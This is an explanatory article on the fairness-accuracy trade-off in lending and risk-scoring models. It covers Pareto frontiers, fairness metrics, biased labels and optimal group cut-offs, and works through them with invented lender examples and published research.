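# The trade-off between predictive performance and fairness: computing the frontier and reporting its cost

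## What is traded, and what a frontier shows

Banks, employers, courts and hospitals use predictive models to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview, pretrial release or medical treatment. Favourable decisions are often more common for some races, sexes or age groups than for others, and since about 2016 researchers in the field of algorithmic fairness have developed ways to measure and reduce these differences. Reducing them often makes a model predict a little worse or earn its user a little less, which researchers call the fairness-accuracy trade-off. The models that offer a developer the best accuracy available at their level of fairness form the Pareto frontier, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. The developer can use it to see how much accuracy would be lost with each further reduction in the difference between groups.

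### From features to a decision

A lender holds a set of facts about each applicant, called features, such as income, existing debts and missed payments. A developer uses records of past loans to fit a formula that turns the features into a score, a single number that rises with the estimated chance of repayment. The lender then picks a cut-off and approves everyone above it. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) uses the example of US credit scores, which run from 300 to 850. Lenders commonly used 620 as the cut-off for prime-rate loans, and about 18% of people with that score fell at least 90 days behind on some debt within the next two years.

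Raising the cut-off turns away more people who would have defaulted, but also more who would have repaid. A developer can change who gets a loan by using a different score or a different cut-off, and either change can affect both accuracy and fairness.

### Measuring performance and disparity

An invented lender has 1,000 applicants, half from a protected group, which is one that anti-discrimination law covers, and half from a comparison group. The table includes what refused applicants would have done if they had been given a loan, which no real lender observes.

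| | Comparison group | Protected group |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 500 | 500 |
| Would repay | 300 | 240 |
| Approved | 300 | 225 |
| Approved and would repay | 255 | 180 |

Performance means how well a model serves its user's purpose. The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of decisions that are correct. This lender approved 435 people who would repay and refused 370 who would not, so its accuracy is 80.5%. Accuracy counts both kinds of mistake equally, but lenders seldom do. In Hardt and colleagues' lending example, lending to someone who defaults costs about 4.6 times as much as refusing someone who would repay, so profit is a better measure.

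AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the chance that a randomly drawn repayer has a higher score than a randomly drawn defaulter. An AUC of 0.80 means that the score puts 80% of such pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for random guessing. AUC is calculated without a cut-off, so a reviewer can't tell from it alone how many people in each group get loans.

Disparity is the size of the difference between groups on a chosen fairness metric. The selection-rate gap is the difference between the groups' shares of favourable decisions. If 60% of the comparison group and 45% of the protected group get a loan, the gap is 15 percentage points. The adverse impact ratio (AIR) divides the protected group's rate by the comparison group's, here 45/60, or 0.75. Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, trace the ratio to the 80% rule of the US Equal Employment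 Opportunity Commission, a rule of thumb that treats a ratio under 0.8 as a warning sign. The gap and the ratio can disagree about which disparity is larger. Approval rates of 10% and 5% give a gap of 5 points and a ratio of 0.5, while rates of 90% and 80% give a larger gap of 10 points but a ratio of 0.89, which is above the 0.8 threshold.

The true-positive-rate gap compares approval rates only among applicants who would repay. The lender approved 255 of 300 such applicants in the comparison group (85%) and 180 of 240 in the protected group (75%), so the gap is 10 points. Hardt and colleagues call a gap of zero "equal opportunity".

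### Dominance and the frontier

Suppose the lender's staff train four alternatives to the model in use, the baseline model, and test all five on the same 1,000 applicants.

| Model | Accuracy | Wrong decisions | Selection-rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (baseline) | 80.5% | 195 | 15 points |
| 2 | 80.2% | 198 | 11 points |
| 3 | 79.9% | 201 | 12 points |
| 4 | 79.0% | 210 | 6 points |
| 5 | 76.0% | 240 | 2 points |

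Model 2 makes fewer mistakes than Model 3 and leaves a smaller gap, so it dominates Model 3. One model dominates another if it matches or beats it on both performance and disparity, and beats it on at least one. A manager who cares only about accuracy, an advocate who cares only about the gap, and anyone who gives some weight to each all prefer Model 2, so nobody has a reason to choose Model 3 while Model 2 is available. *To the Fairness Frontier and Beyond* (Little, Weylandt and Allen, 2022) makes the same point about any dominated model in a collection.

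The argument assumes that the two columns include everything that matters. Model 3 might be easier to explain to refused applicants. Or Model 2 might have a smaller gap because it refuses more of the comparison group (levelling down), whereas Model 3 approves more of the protected group. In either case, someone could reasonably prefer Model 3. The honest way to justify that preference is to add the missing consideration as a third measure, or to exclude Model 2 from the outset and explain why.

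Models 1, 2, 4 and 5 remain, and they are the Pareto frontier of this collection because no model in the list dominates any of them. Little and colleagues find such a frontier by sorting the models from fairest to least fair, then going through them once and keeping each one whose accuracy exceeds the best so far. Here the method keeps Models 5, 4 and 2, drops Model 3 because its 79.9% accuracy is below the 80.2% already reached, and keeps Model 1. The plotted curve is a staircase. For example, a lender that must bring its gap under 10 points has no better option on the list than Model 4, even though Model 4 reduces the gap more than required. The method also works with other measures. *FairPOT* (2025) applies it with AUC as the performance measure and, for disparity, a difference in how well the score ranks members of one group against members of the other.

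Suppose a sixth model had 80.0% accuracy and a gap of 11 points. Model 2 would dominate it, because it has the same gap and higher accuracy, but no model in the list beats the sixth model on both measures. Wei and Niethammer (2020) call such models "weakly" Pareto optimal in *The Fairness-Accuracy Pareto Front*, and warn that their search method can return them. A new model can also displace one already on the frontier. If the staff trained a model with 79.5% accuracy and a gap of 5 points, Model 4 would no longer be on the frontier.

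### Marginal cost

The slope between neighbouring models on the frontier is the marginal cost, or the performance lost for the next unit of disparity removed. Moving from Model 1 to Model 2 narrows the gap by 4 points and lowers accuracy by 0.3 points, a loss of 0.075 points of accuracy per point of gap. This loss rises to 0.24 points from Model 2 to Model 4 and 0.75 points from Model 4 to Model 5, ten times the loss in the first move. The three moves add 3, 12 and 30 wrong decisions per thousand applicants.

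Each further reduction in the gap tends to lose more accuracy than the last because the changes that lose the least are made first. A lender that wants only accuracy approves everyone with a better than even chance of repaying. Compared with rejecting them, approving someone with a 49% chance adds an average of 0.02 mistakes, while approving someone with a 30% chance adds 0.4. A lender that wants to narrow a gap with the least loss of accuracy therefore begins with applicants close to the cut-off, and when those run out it has to reverse clearer cases. Menon and Williamson prove that, for a family of measures that includes accuracy and the selection-rate gap, the best possible curve is convex, meaning that the performance lost for an equal further reduction never decreases as the gap narrows. They caution that the proof does not carry over to the ratio.

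A few trained models may not form a smooth curve, but Little and colleagues point out that a lender can reach points between two of them by choosing between them at random. If a coin toss assigns each applicant to Model 2 or Model 4, the expected accuracy is 79.6% and the expected gap is 8.5 points, both exactly halfway between the two models' values. They add that randomisation sometimes conflicts with transparency and audit requirements.

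### Why a trade arises

A single cut-off for everyone produces different detention rates whenever the groups' scores are distributed differently around it. In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) estimated the risk of arrest for a violent crime within two years for 3,377 defendants in Broward County, Florida. A single cut-off that detained the riskiest 30% detained 40% of black defendants and 18% of white defendants. A larger share of black defendants had high scores, partly because more of them had prior arrests, a strong predictor in the data. (Whether arrests track offending equally well in both groups is a question about the labels.) In a simulation where two groups had the same mean risk, the group with more people at the high end still had the higher detention rate.

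The same authors prove that the single cut-off is also the best rule for a decision-maker who weighs harms and benefits the same way for everyone. A rule that equalises detention rates must therefore depart from that cut-off. If the number of detainees is fixed, such a rule detains some lower-risk people and releases an equal number of higher-risk people.

A more general argument does not depend on data. If the lender searches for the most accurate rule among all rules, then among those with a gap of at most 10 points, then among those with a gap of at most 5, each later search covers only rules that were already available in the one before, so it cannot find a more accurate rule. As Menon and Williamson write, "demanding more fairness can never improve performance".

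That holds for the best rule under each requirement, on the same data and for the same target, but not for whatever model a firm happens to run. A lender using Model 3 could improve both performance and fairness by switching to Model 2. Any level of fairness that the most accurate rule already reaches can be required without losing performance, so the curve of lost performance starts flat. The length of this flat stretch depends on alignment, Menon and Williamson's term for how far the features that predict the outcome also predict group membership. In their simplest illustration, a single feature runs from −1 to 1, the outcome switches from bad to good at 0, and group membership switches at some other point, *t*. As *t* moves away from 0, feature values become less informative about both outcome and group at once, and the flat stretch grows.

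The choice of metric matters as much. If the invented lender could forecast perfectly, it would approve exactly those applicants who will repay. The true-positive-rate gap would disappear, since all of them would get loans. But the selection-rate gap would be 12 points, because 60% of one group repays and 48% of the other, and closing it would take at least 60 deliberate mistakes per thousand applicants. Little and colleagues cite a proof by Zhao and Gordon that when such underlying rates differ, the difference sets a minimum error for any rule with equal selection rates. Better prediction can therefore bring the accuracy lost to equal opportunity close to zero, but it cannot do that for equal selection rates.

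### A short history

Early work measured what is lost by requiring exact equality. In 2016 Hardt and colleagues used 301,536 credit scores from 2003 to calculate how much of the maximum profit a lender would keep under different rules: 99.3% with one cut-off for all races, 92.8% with equal true positive rates, 80.2% with equal approval rates among repayers and also among defaulters, and 69.8% with equal approval rates overall. In 2017 Corbett-Davies and colleagues treated fairness as a constraint on an optimisation problem. They estimated that equal detention rates in Broward County would raise violent crime by released defendants by 9%, and equal false positive rates by 7%. Each of these figures is a single point at the far end of a curve. In *The cost of fairness in binary classification* (2018), Menon and Williamson traced the rest of the curve by allowing partial fairness, and called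 the result the "fairness frontier". In 2020 Wei and Niethammer used Pareto optimality to compute a set of neural networks, from the most accurate to the fairest, which a regulator could consult before choosing one.

### Three things called "the frontier"

Researchers use "frontier" for three different curves: the best trade-offs that any possible rule could achieve, the best that one class of models could achieve, and the curve that a developer estimates from finite data.

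The limit for any possible rule is taken over every way of turning a given set of features into decisions. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026) defines its frontier this way, over all measurable functions, and Wang, He and colleagues, in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination*, look for the bound that no model can pass on a fixed data distribution. Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, prove that for a wide range of fairness metrics the position of this limit depends on the population, the gains and losses at stake and the metric, but not on the technique used to build the model. Liang, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm Design*, find that a property of the inputs determines the frontier's shape, so a lender that adds rent payments to its data, or stops using postcodes, may face a different limit.

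A single class of models can at best reach that limit, and often falls short of it. Wilms and Heitz found an example in the Adult Income dataset, US census records from which a model predicts who earns more than $50,000 a year. They ran a published training algorithm by Liu and Vicente, then drew a second curve by applying a separate cut-off for each group to the estimates of an ordinary logistic regression. The second curve clearly dominated the first. At least part of the shortfall comes from the algorithm itself, because it fell short even at the most accurate end of the curve, where the best rule has the same cut-off for both groups and knowing the group is no help. Elsewhere, the gap may also arise because the cut-offs used group membership and the algorithm did not.

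Any frontier plotted from real records is an estimate. It can fall below the true limit because the developers never tried the right model, or above it because, among many models tested on a few hundred people, some look good by luck and remain after dominated models are removed. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) builds on theory that assumes full knowledge of the population, and works out how the size and make-up of each group's sample affect the trade-off a decision-maker can achieve. Others try to estimate the limit across all possible rules directly. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) does so one point at a time, and argues that this recovers the true curve with high probability.

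If a bank's staff train fifty models and none dominates the baseline, a better model may still exist, because the result covers only those fifty models on that test set. Wilms and Heitz make this point about the less discriminatory alternative (LDA), which in US law is a practice that serves the same business need with less disparity. They note that a frontier built over a restricted set of rules does not settle whether an LDA exists. A frontier computed over all possible rules, however, may include rules that the bank could never lawfully use, such as a separate cut-off for each race. A curve therefore means little until its maker states the feasible set, that is, all the combinations of performance and disparity that the bank could reach within stated limits on data, models and law.

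## Choosing the measures, the data and the permitted changes

A bank can draw many trade-off curves from one set of loan records. It can measure performance by accuracy or by profit, compare the groups' approval rates or their true positive rates, and allow or forbid a separate cut-off for each group. The same model can appear to give up little performance for fairness on one curve and a lot on another. Staff should write down their choices, with reasons, before seeing the results, because otherwise they can pick the curve that makes their favoured model look best.

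### The performance measure

Accuracy is easy to explain, but it doesn't show which mistakes a model makes. The invented lender's baseline approves 90 people who would default and refuses 105 who would repay, a total of 195 mistakes. If a default costs 4.6 times as much as a refused repayer, the ratio in Hardt and colleagues' example, these mistakes cost as much as refusing 519 repayers. Model 4 makes 210 mistakes, so its accuracy is 1.5 points lower than the baseline's, however the mistakes are split. If 85 are approved defaulters and 125 are refused repayers, they cost as much as 516 refused repayers, slightly less than the baseline's mistakes. If the split is 110 and 100, they cost as much as 606 refused repayers, 17% more than the baseline's.

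Profit takes the difference into account, but estimates of profit depend on interest rates and on how much the lender recovers after a default. Both change with the economy, and outsiders can't easily check them. A developer who uses profit should state the assumed cost ratio and redraw the curve with a higher and a lower ratio.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic (KS), which is common in credit scoring, describes the score rather than the decisions, as AUC does. It is the largest gap, at any cut-off, between the share of repayers approved and the share of defaulters approved. At the baseline's cut-off those shares are 80.6% and 19.6%, a gap of 61 percentage points. AUC and KS suit a lender that has not settled its cut-off, or whose loan officers consult the score but make their own decisions. Their weakness is that they can change even when every decision stays the same.

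The choice of performance measure can reverse a verdict on a method. *ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) tested ten fairness methods on US census survey records. One method, which sets a separate cut-off for each group, matched the 78.8% accuracy of an ordinary model while nearly equalising the rates of positive decisions between two groups. But its AUC was only about 0.70, against 0.81 for the ordinary model, because the method is designed to make yes-or-no decisions, not to preserve the ranking of scores.

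### The fairness metric and the harm behind it

A curve can show only one fairness metric, and each metric measures a different harm. The baseline's gap depends on which metric the lender picks.

| Rate | Comparison group | Protected group | Gap | Harm at issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants approved | 60% | 45% | 15 points | Unequal access to credit |
| Repayers approved | 85% | 75% | 10 points | Creditworthy people turned away |
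| Defaulters approved | 22.5% | 17.3% | 5.2 points | People left with debts they can't repay |
| Approved applicants who repay | 85% | 80% | 5 points | Approvals less reliable for one group |

The selection-rate gap in the first row is practical because the lender can calculate it without knowing who would have repaid. Its drawback is that the lender can close the gap by making bad loans. If the lender approved 75 more protected applicants, chosen at random from the 275 it refuses, approval rates would be equal, but only about 16 of the 75 would repay.

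In *Modernizing Fair Lending*, Caro, Gillis and Nelson (2024) use random approval to show what can go wrong when regulators look only at equal outcomes. They argue that US fair-lending enforcement has neglected "differential validity", meaning that lenders predict repayment less accurately for some groups than for others, partly because credit files hold less information about minorities. They propose that regulators weigh both equal outcomes and equal accuracy, which can conflict because better data on a protected group may widen the gap in approvals.

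The true-positive-rate gap is a suitable measure when the complaint is that a lender turns away people who deserve credit, but to calculate it the lender has to know which refused applicants would have repaid. Narrowing one gap can widen another, so a developer who plots only one fairness metric should still report the others.

### How fairness metrics conflict

A developer can find some of these conflicts before training anything. Kim, Chen and Talwalkar (2020), in *FACT*, start from four counts in each group: approved repayers, refused repayers, approved defaulters and refused defaulters. The data fix some of the totals, so here the repayers must add up to 300 in one group and 240 in the other. Most fairness metrics become simple equations in these eight counts. A computer can then check whether any set of counts satisfies several metrics at once, and find the fewest mistakes such a set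 can contain.

If the lender wants both equal approval rates and "equalised odds", meaning that both groups have the same true positive rate, *t*, and the same false positive rate, *f*, it would approve 0.60*t* + 0.40*f* of the comparison group and 0.48*t* + 0.52*f* of the protected group. These approval rates differ by 0.12(*t* − *f*), so they are equal only when *t* equals *f*. Defaulters then get loans as often as repayers do, and the lender's most accurate option is to approve everyone, which is right 54% of the time. Chai, Lu and Wang (2026) prove in *Rethinking Pareto Frontier* that, in general, when the groups' underlying rates differ, a classifier that meets both standards exactly is no more accurate than one that gives everybody the same answer.

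By the same formula, if the lender met equalised odds and kept the baseline's 61-point distance between *t* and *f*, a selection-rate gap of 7.3 points would remain. To reach a compromise gap of 5 points, it would have to let the distance shrink to about 42 points.

Kim and colleagues list other conflicts. A score is calibrated if it matches the actual repayment rate in every group, so that 70% of people given a 70% chance of repaying do repay. They show that a calibrated score with only two levels can give equal approval rates only if the groups repay at equal rates, and can satisfy equalised odds only if repayment rates are equal or the score predicts perfectly. However, on their three datasets, requiring equal average scores among repayers did not lower accuracy further once a model already had to satisfy both equalised odds and equal approval rates.

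Enforcing some fairness metrics also reduces accuracy more than enforcing others. Chai and colleagues computed frontiers for three datasets, including Adult and the COMPAS records of criminal defendants. The frontier for equalised odds was almost flat, while the one for equal selection rates fell noticeably as the requirement tightened. They criticise the frontier that Kim and colleagues draw for a trained model by flipping some of its decisions at random. Several real methods did better than that supposed limit.

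Their own flat curve also needs careful reading, because it is an upper limit on accuracy, and a developer shouldn't quote it as the accuracy lost by equalising odds. The calculation caps each group's accuracy at what ordinary training achieves, but does not check that any model could reach the error rates it selects. For the invented lender, it would allow a true positive rate of 92% and a false positive rate of 33% in both groups with no loss of accuracy. The models that Chai and colleagues trained did lose accuracy. On COMPAS, their method's accuracy fell from 65.6% to 63.9% when it nearly eliminated the difference in error rates, and to 64.2% when it nearly equalised selection rates.

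### The groups, and how anyone knows who is in them

Splitting applicants into two groups keeps the samples large, but it can hide a disadvantage to a smaller group within one of them. Defrance and colleagues measured the largest relative difference between any group's average score and the overall average, using one unmodified model and three ways of grouping people. The difference was 4.6% with two groups, 17% with sex, age and race considered one at a time, and 48% with combinations such as older black women. Dividing groups further can raise this figure but not lower it, and some of the rise may be noise from small samples. The developer should therefore choose the groups based on the harm under investigation and the available sample, and name them before anyone looks at the gaps.

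Records often don't include group membership. US lenders generally can't ask about race on consumer loans other than mortgages, so analysts estimate it. A common method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, uses the racial make-up of people with the applicant's surname and of the applicant's neighbourhood to calculate the probability that the applicant belongs to each group. Asking applicants to volunteer the information gives better data on those who answer, but they may differ from those who don't.

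Errors in estimated group membership distort the curve. Suppose that a fifth of the people placed in each of the lender's groups really belong to the other, and that these errors are unrelated to who gets a loan. The apparent approval rates would be 57% and 48%, so a true gap of 15 points would look like 9. If the errors do depend on something that affects approval, the gap can look too large instead. For example, protected applicants in richer, mostly comparison-group neighbourhoods are more likely both to be misplaced and to get a loan, and counting them in the comparison group widens the apparent gap. Analysts can reduce the distortion by using the group probabilities instead of assigning everyone to the most likely group, although this doesn't remove errors that depend on something affecting approval. The best check is a subsample whose members have reported their own group.

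### The baseline and the permitted changes

The natural baseline is the model in use, since that is what applicants face now. For a new product it may have to be the model the developer proposes. A poor baseline makes the accuracy lost to fairness look smaller. Moving to Model 4 loses 1.5 points of accuracy from Model 1 but only 0.9 from Model 3, which is a poor baseline because Model 2 dominates it. Defrance and colleagues cite work by Islam and others, who improved fairness without losing performance just by tuning the training settings. A developer should tune the baseline as carefully as the alternatives, or gains from tuning will be mistaken for gains from fairness methods.

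The analyst must also decide which changes the search may make. A developer who can alter the training data or the training procedure can look for a different score, but a bank that buys its score from a vendor usually can't do either. Changing cut-offs requires only the finished scores. But if each group has its own cut-off, the bank must know every applicant's group when it decides, which raises privacy problems and may be illegal. In Defrance and colleagues' tests, it was hard to reach very small disparities with methods that altered only the training data.

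The developer may also be free to add features. *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* (Dutta, Wei and colleagues, 2019) proves that a new feature makes a group's good and bad risks easier to tell apart only if it carries information about the outcome that the existing features lack. Rent payments might provide such information for people with short credit histories. *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* (Cooper and Abrams, 2021) objects that extra data is often collected from groups that are already more heavily watched. Dutta and colleagues answer that loan applicants have chosen to apply and may want the chance to provide more information, and that a firm can collect the extra feature from everyone. Either way, the firm should say which new data it considered and why it ruled any out.

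### The objection from biased and missing outcomes

All these choices rest on the assumption that the recorded outcomes are correct. Cooper and Abrams dispute this, and their objection applies to the whole method. Developers measure accuracy by setting some records aside and counting how often the model agrees with the label, the outcome written in each record. The labels come from a history that includes discrimination. In Cooper and Abrams's example, US lenders denied loans to qualified black applicants and marked them as likely defaulters. If a model later approves such an applicant, it is right, but the test counts the approval as an error. A fairer model can therefore lose measured accuracy because it has stopped repeating that discrimination. On this view, the curve shows a trade-off between fairness and agreement with past unfair decisions.

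Cooper and Abrams also object to the phrase "cost of fairness" because it implies that fairness must be justified, when one could as reasonably speak of the cost of accuracy.

A label can be recorded accurately and still be the wrong thing to predict. *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI*, a draft paper by Cofone (2025), gives the example of risk scores for defendants. Courts want to know who will commit another crime, but the data record who was arrested again. If police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, even a perfect forecast of arrests is a biased forecast of crime, and more arrest data won't correct the bias.

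Lenders also have a problem called selective labels. The invented lender knows that 435 of the 525 people it approved repaid their loans, but not whether the 475 it refused would have repaid. It therefore can't calculate its 80.5% accuracy or its 10-point true-positive-rate gap. If it tests alternatives only on past borrowers, it will penalise a model for refusing people who repaid, but give it no credit for approving good applicants whom the old model turned away. Some of the apparent loss in performance from changing the model then comes from how the lender collected its data.

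### When a fairness constraint raises true accuracy

Several formal results support the objection. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, consider two groups that are equally likely to succeed, and training data in which some of one group's successes are missing or recorded as failures. For example, suppose the best possible rule would approve 90 people in the disadvantaged group, of whom 60 would repay and 30 would not. If two-thirds of the repayers are missing from the data, 20 repayers and 30 defaulters remain, and a learner that does not correct for the missing records refuses all such people.

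If true positive rates must be equal, a rule that refuses every repayer in the disadvantaged group must also refuse every repayer in the other group, which would add many mistakes. The true best rule satisfies the requirement even on the biased data, because deleting or mislabelling repayers at random doesn't change the share of those still recorded as repayers whom the rule approves. Blum and Stangl prove that the rule that is most accurate on the biased data under this constraint is then also the most accurate in reality. This holds for any amount of such bias if the disadvantaged group makes up at most a quarter of the population and fewer than a third of true outcomes differ from what the best rule predicts.

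The choice of metric also affects whether a fairness constraint recovers the best rule. Requiring equal selection rates fails when successes are missing from the data. Equalised odds fails when successes are mislabelled, because repayers mislabelled as defaulters look like false positives and make the best rule appear to break the constraint. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the recovery result to arbitrary data distributions and model classes, provided that the most accurate classifier is itself fair and robust.

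Wick and colleagues tested the idea in 2019 by adding increasing amounts of bias to a dataset and evaluating models on both the biased and the fair versions. They concluded that the trade-off is a false notion. According to *How to be fair?* (2024), which reviews their experiment, they also acknowledged that every fairness-aware model failed under selection bias (where the data leave people out unevenly), except one that learned partly from unlabelled records.

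Dutta and colleagues are often cited alongside these results, but they assume that the labels are correct and the bias is in the features. In their example, qualified people in both groups have test scores averaging 4. Unqualified people average 0 in the privileged group and 1 in the other, so the test is worse at separating qualified from unqualified people in the second group. The most accurate cut-offs are 2 for the privileged group and 2.5 for the other. Lowering the higher cut-off to 2 equalises the true positive rates but raises the second group's error rate from 6.7% to 9.1%. Dutta and colleagues then show that one can always construct an "ideal" population in which the fair rule is also the most accurate. In the example, this is a population where unqualified people in both groups average 0. But a lender has to decide about its actual applicants, and the fair rule makes more mistakes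 among them.

Blum and Stangl's proof likewise assumes that the groups are equally likely to succeed, which the data can't confirm. The lender's records show 240 repayers among 500 protected applicants, against 300 in the comparison group. If these records were the only evidence, the lower figure could reflect a true difference in repayment. It could also arise if 300 protected applicants would repay but the records misclassified one in five of them. The lost accuracy is real in the first case but at least partly an artefact in the second, and no calculation on the same records can show which case holds.

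### Defending and testing the target

Despite this objection, a curve can be informative even when its target is imperfect. Whatever the target, the best achievable performance on it can't rise as the constraint tightens. Cofone is right that this doesn't establish a general conflict between fairness and accuracy. But the curve shows a lender how much it would lose on the outcome it has chosen, and if that outcome is money repaid, the loss is financial, whatever the history behind it. The curve's usefulness therefore depends on how close the label is to what the user needs to predict. Repayment is close for a lender. A former loan officer's opinion of an applicant is much further away, and arrest is a doubtful proxy for crime.

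The defence should begin by explaining who recorded the label, whether someone's judgement entered into it, and whether the same conduct would have produced the same record in every group. Then the developer can redraw the curve with a second outcome that has different weaknesses. Defrance and colleagues did this with data on 856 school pupils, training models on people's predictions of how the pupils would do. The fairer models were less accurate when scored against those predictions, but more accurate when scored against the pupils' actual results. The methods with the best trade-offs on the first test did worse on the second. This shows that the slope of the curve can change sign, although the dataset is small and few others contain both kinds of label.

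The lender could run the same check. Suppose it labels anyone who falls 30 days behind a defaulter, and that 60 protected applicants with this label would repay in full. The baseline approves 20 of them and Model 4 approves 30. The results with full repayment as the outcome are as follows.

| Outcome used | Baseline mistakes | Model 4 mistakes | Baseline true-positive-rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
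| Never 30 days behind | 195 | 210 | 10 points |
| Repaid in full | 215 | 210 | 18 points |

Model 4 is now more accurate than the baseline, and the baseline's disparity is larger than it seemed. The gap changes because these labelling errors, unlike Blum and Stangl's, are concentrated among people the baseline refuses. Late payment may still cost the lender money, so the lender might prefer a target that subtracts collection expenses from the amount repaid.

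Without a second outcome, the developer can calculate how many labels would have to be wrong to reverse the order of two models. Model 4 makes 15 more mistakes than the baseline. Correcting the label of a wrongly labelled repayer whom Model 4 approves and the baseline refuses narrows that difference by two, so the order would reverse if Model 4 approved at least eight more such people than the baseline did. An audit of a few hundred files could show whether that many is plausible. Cooper and Abrams also recommend varying the assumptions, and quote the economist Edward Leamer's warning that "an inference is not believable if it is fragile".

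Refused applicants need separate treatment because the lender doesn't know whether they would have repaid. Credit bureau records show whether those who later borrowed elsewhere repaid, but people who found another lender may be better risks than those who didn't. The lender can also approve a small random sample of applicants just below its cut-off. Some of them will default, but the lender will learn how people its old model would have refused repay their loans. Until those outcomes arrive, it can report a range. If Model 4 approves 30 people whom the baseline refuses, those approvals raise its accuracy relative to the baseline by 3 points if all 30 repay and lower it by 3 points if all 30 default. That range is wider than the 1.5-point loss the lender set out to measure.

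## Computing the best possible curve from risk scores

A developer can calculate the whole frontier from just each applicant's group and exact chance of repaying, without training another model. No rule based on the lender's features can do better than this frontier, so staff can compare every trained model with it. In practice, the lender's score only estimates the chance of repaying, and errors in the score carry over to the frontier.

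### Six bands of applicants

A second invented lender has 1,000 applicants, 600 in group A and 400 in group B, the protected group. Its score sorts them into six bands. Suppose for now that the score is exactly right, so that in each group 70% of the people in the 0.7 band would repay.

| Chance of repaying | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 240 | 80 |
| 0.7 | 120 | 60 |
| 0.6 | 60 | 40 |
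| 0.4 | 60 | 40 |
| 0.3 | 60 | 60 |
| 0.1 | 60 | 120 |

The most accurate rule approves everyone whose chance of repaying, *p*, is above one half. It approves 420 people in A (70%) and 180 in B (45%), a selection-rate gap of 25 points. Each applicant adds the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p* to the expected number of mistakes. For example, approving someone in the 0.9 band adds 0.1, and so does refusing someone in the 0.1 band. The total is 220 mistakes per thousand applicants, an accuracy of 78.0%, and no rule that uses only these scores and groups can be more accurate.

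### From a price to two cut-offs

To find the rest of the frontier, the lender picks a number λ (lambda), the amount of accuracy it would give up to narrow the gap by one point. It then looks for the rule that minimises

error + λ × gap.

With λ at zero, this gives the most accurate rule again. With a higher λ, the lender accepts more mistakes for a smaller gap.

Each approval changes the error and the gap by fixed amounts, whatever happens to everyone else, so the lender can decide each case separately instead of searching through every combination of a thousand yes-or-no decisions. Refusing someone whose chance of repaying is *p* causes *p* expected mistakes, and approving them causes 1 − *p*. Approval therefore changes the expected number of mistakes by 1 − 2*p*, and the error rate by a thousandth of that.

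If the person belongs to group A, approval also widens the gap by 1/600. Write π for a group's share of the population, so that π is 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, and 1/600 is a thousandth of 1/π. After multiplying everything by a thousand, approving the person lowers the total only if

1 − 2*p* + λ/π < 0, which means *p* > 1/2 + λ/(2π).

An approval in group B narrows the gap, so the sign of the second term flips and the cut-off becomes 1/2 − λ/(2π), where π is now B's share. The favoured group's cut-off therefore rises and the other group's falls. The smaller group's cut-off moves further because one approval changes its approval rate by more.

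Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, reach the same cut-offs through the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from 1933 about statistical tests. A statistician who wants the most powerful test for a given rate of false alarms ranks the possible observations by how much power each one adds per unit of false alarm. A lender that wants the most accuracy for a given gap can rank applicants in the same way. (Anyone checking the formula in their paper should use the general version. The corollary for selection rates leaves out the 2 in front of π in one place, though the next line has it.)

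### Why λ is the marginal cost

If a rule minimises error + λ × gap, then λ is the slope of the frontier at that rule, in points of accuracy per point of gap. Any rule with a gap one point smaller must lose at least λ points of accuracy, because otherwise its total would be below the minimum. By the same reasoning, a lender that tolerates one more point of gap can gain at most λ points of accuracy. A developer who raises λ from zero in small steps gets each rule on the frontier, together with the rate at which accuracy falls as the gap shrinks further.

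With six bands, the lender can also list the possible changes and sort them by how much predictive performance each would lose. Changing the decision for one person moves the gap by a sixth of a percentage point in group A and by a quarter of a point in group B.

| Change | People | Accuracy points lost per person | Points of gap closed per person | Marginal cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve B's 0.4 band | 40 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
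| Refuse A's 0.6 band | 60 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Approve B's 0.3 band | 60 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Refuse A's 0.7 band | 120 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Approve B's 0.1 band | 120 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Refuse A's 0.9 band | 240 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.48 |

The lender works down the list until the gap is small enough. Approving B's 0.4 band reduces the gap from 25 points to 15, and refusing A's 0.6 band reduces it to 5. Approving 20 of the 60 people in B's 0.3 band then closes the gap, and accuracy falls to 75.2%. Approving someone from B's 0.4 band loses the same accuracy as refusing someone from A's 0.6 band, and it closes more of the gap only because B is the smaller group.

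The formula should agree with the list. At λ = 0.12, A's cut-off is 0.5 + 0.12/1.2 = 0.60, and B's is 0.5 − 0.12/0.8 = 0.35. The lender therefore approves B's 0.4 band and refuses its 0.3 band. A's 0.6 band is exactly at the cut-off, so approving or refusing those people gives the same total. This matches the list, where 0.12 is the marginal cost of refusing them.

A lender that wants a gap of 10 points can refuse 30 of those 60 people, chosen at random. Zeng and colleagues show that such a lottery is sometimes unavoidable when many people share a score. When scores vary continuously, almost nobody lands exactly on a cut-off, so the lender doesn't need a lottery. Grouping scores into bands also makes the curve a series of straight line segments. The best rule is the same for any λ between 0.08 and 0.12, and it has a gap of 15 points.

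Refusing group A's 0.6 band turns away 60 people, 36 of whom would have repaid, and helps nobody in group B. It appears in the solution because refusing people in A narrows the selection-rate gap, just as approving people in B does. A lender that objects to levelling down has to exclude such changes beforehand and accept a steeper curve. With those changes excluded, narrowing the gap from 15 points to 5 would mean approving 40 people from B's 0.3 band, at 0.16 per point instead of 0.12.

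### The same derivation for other measures

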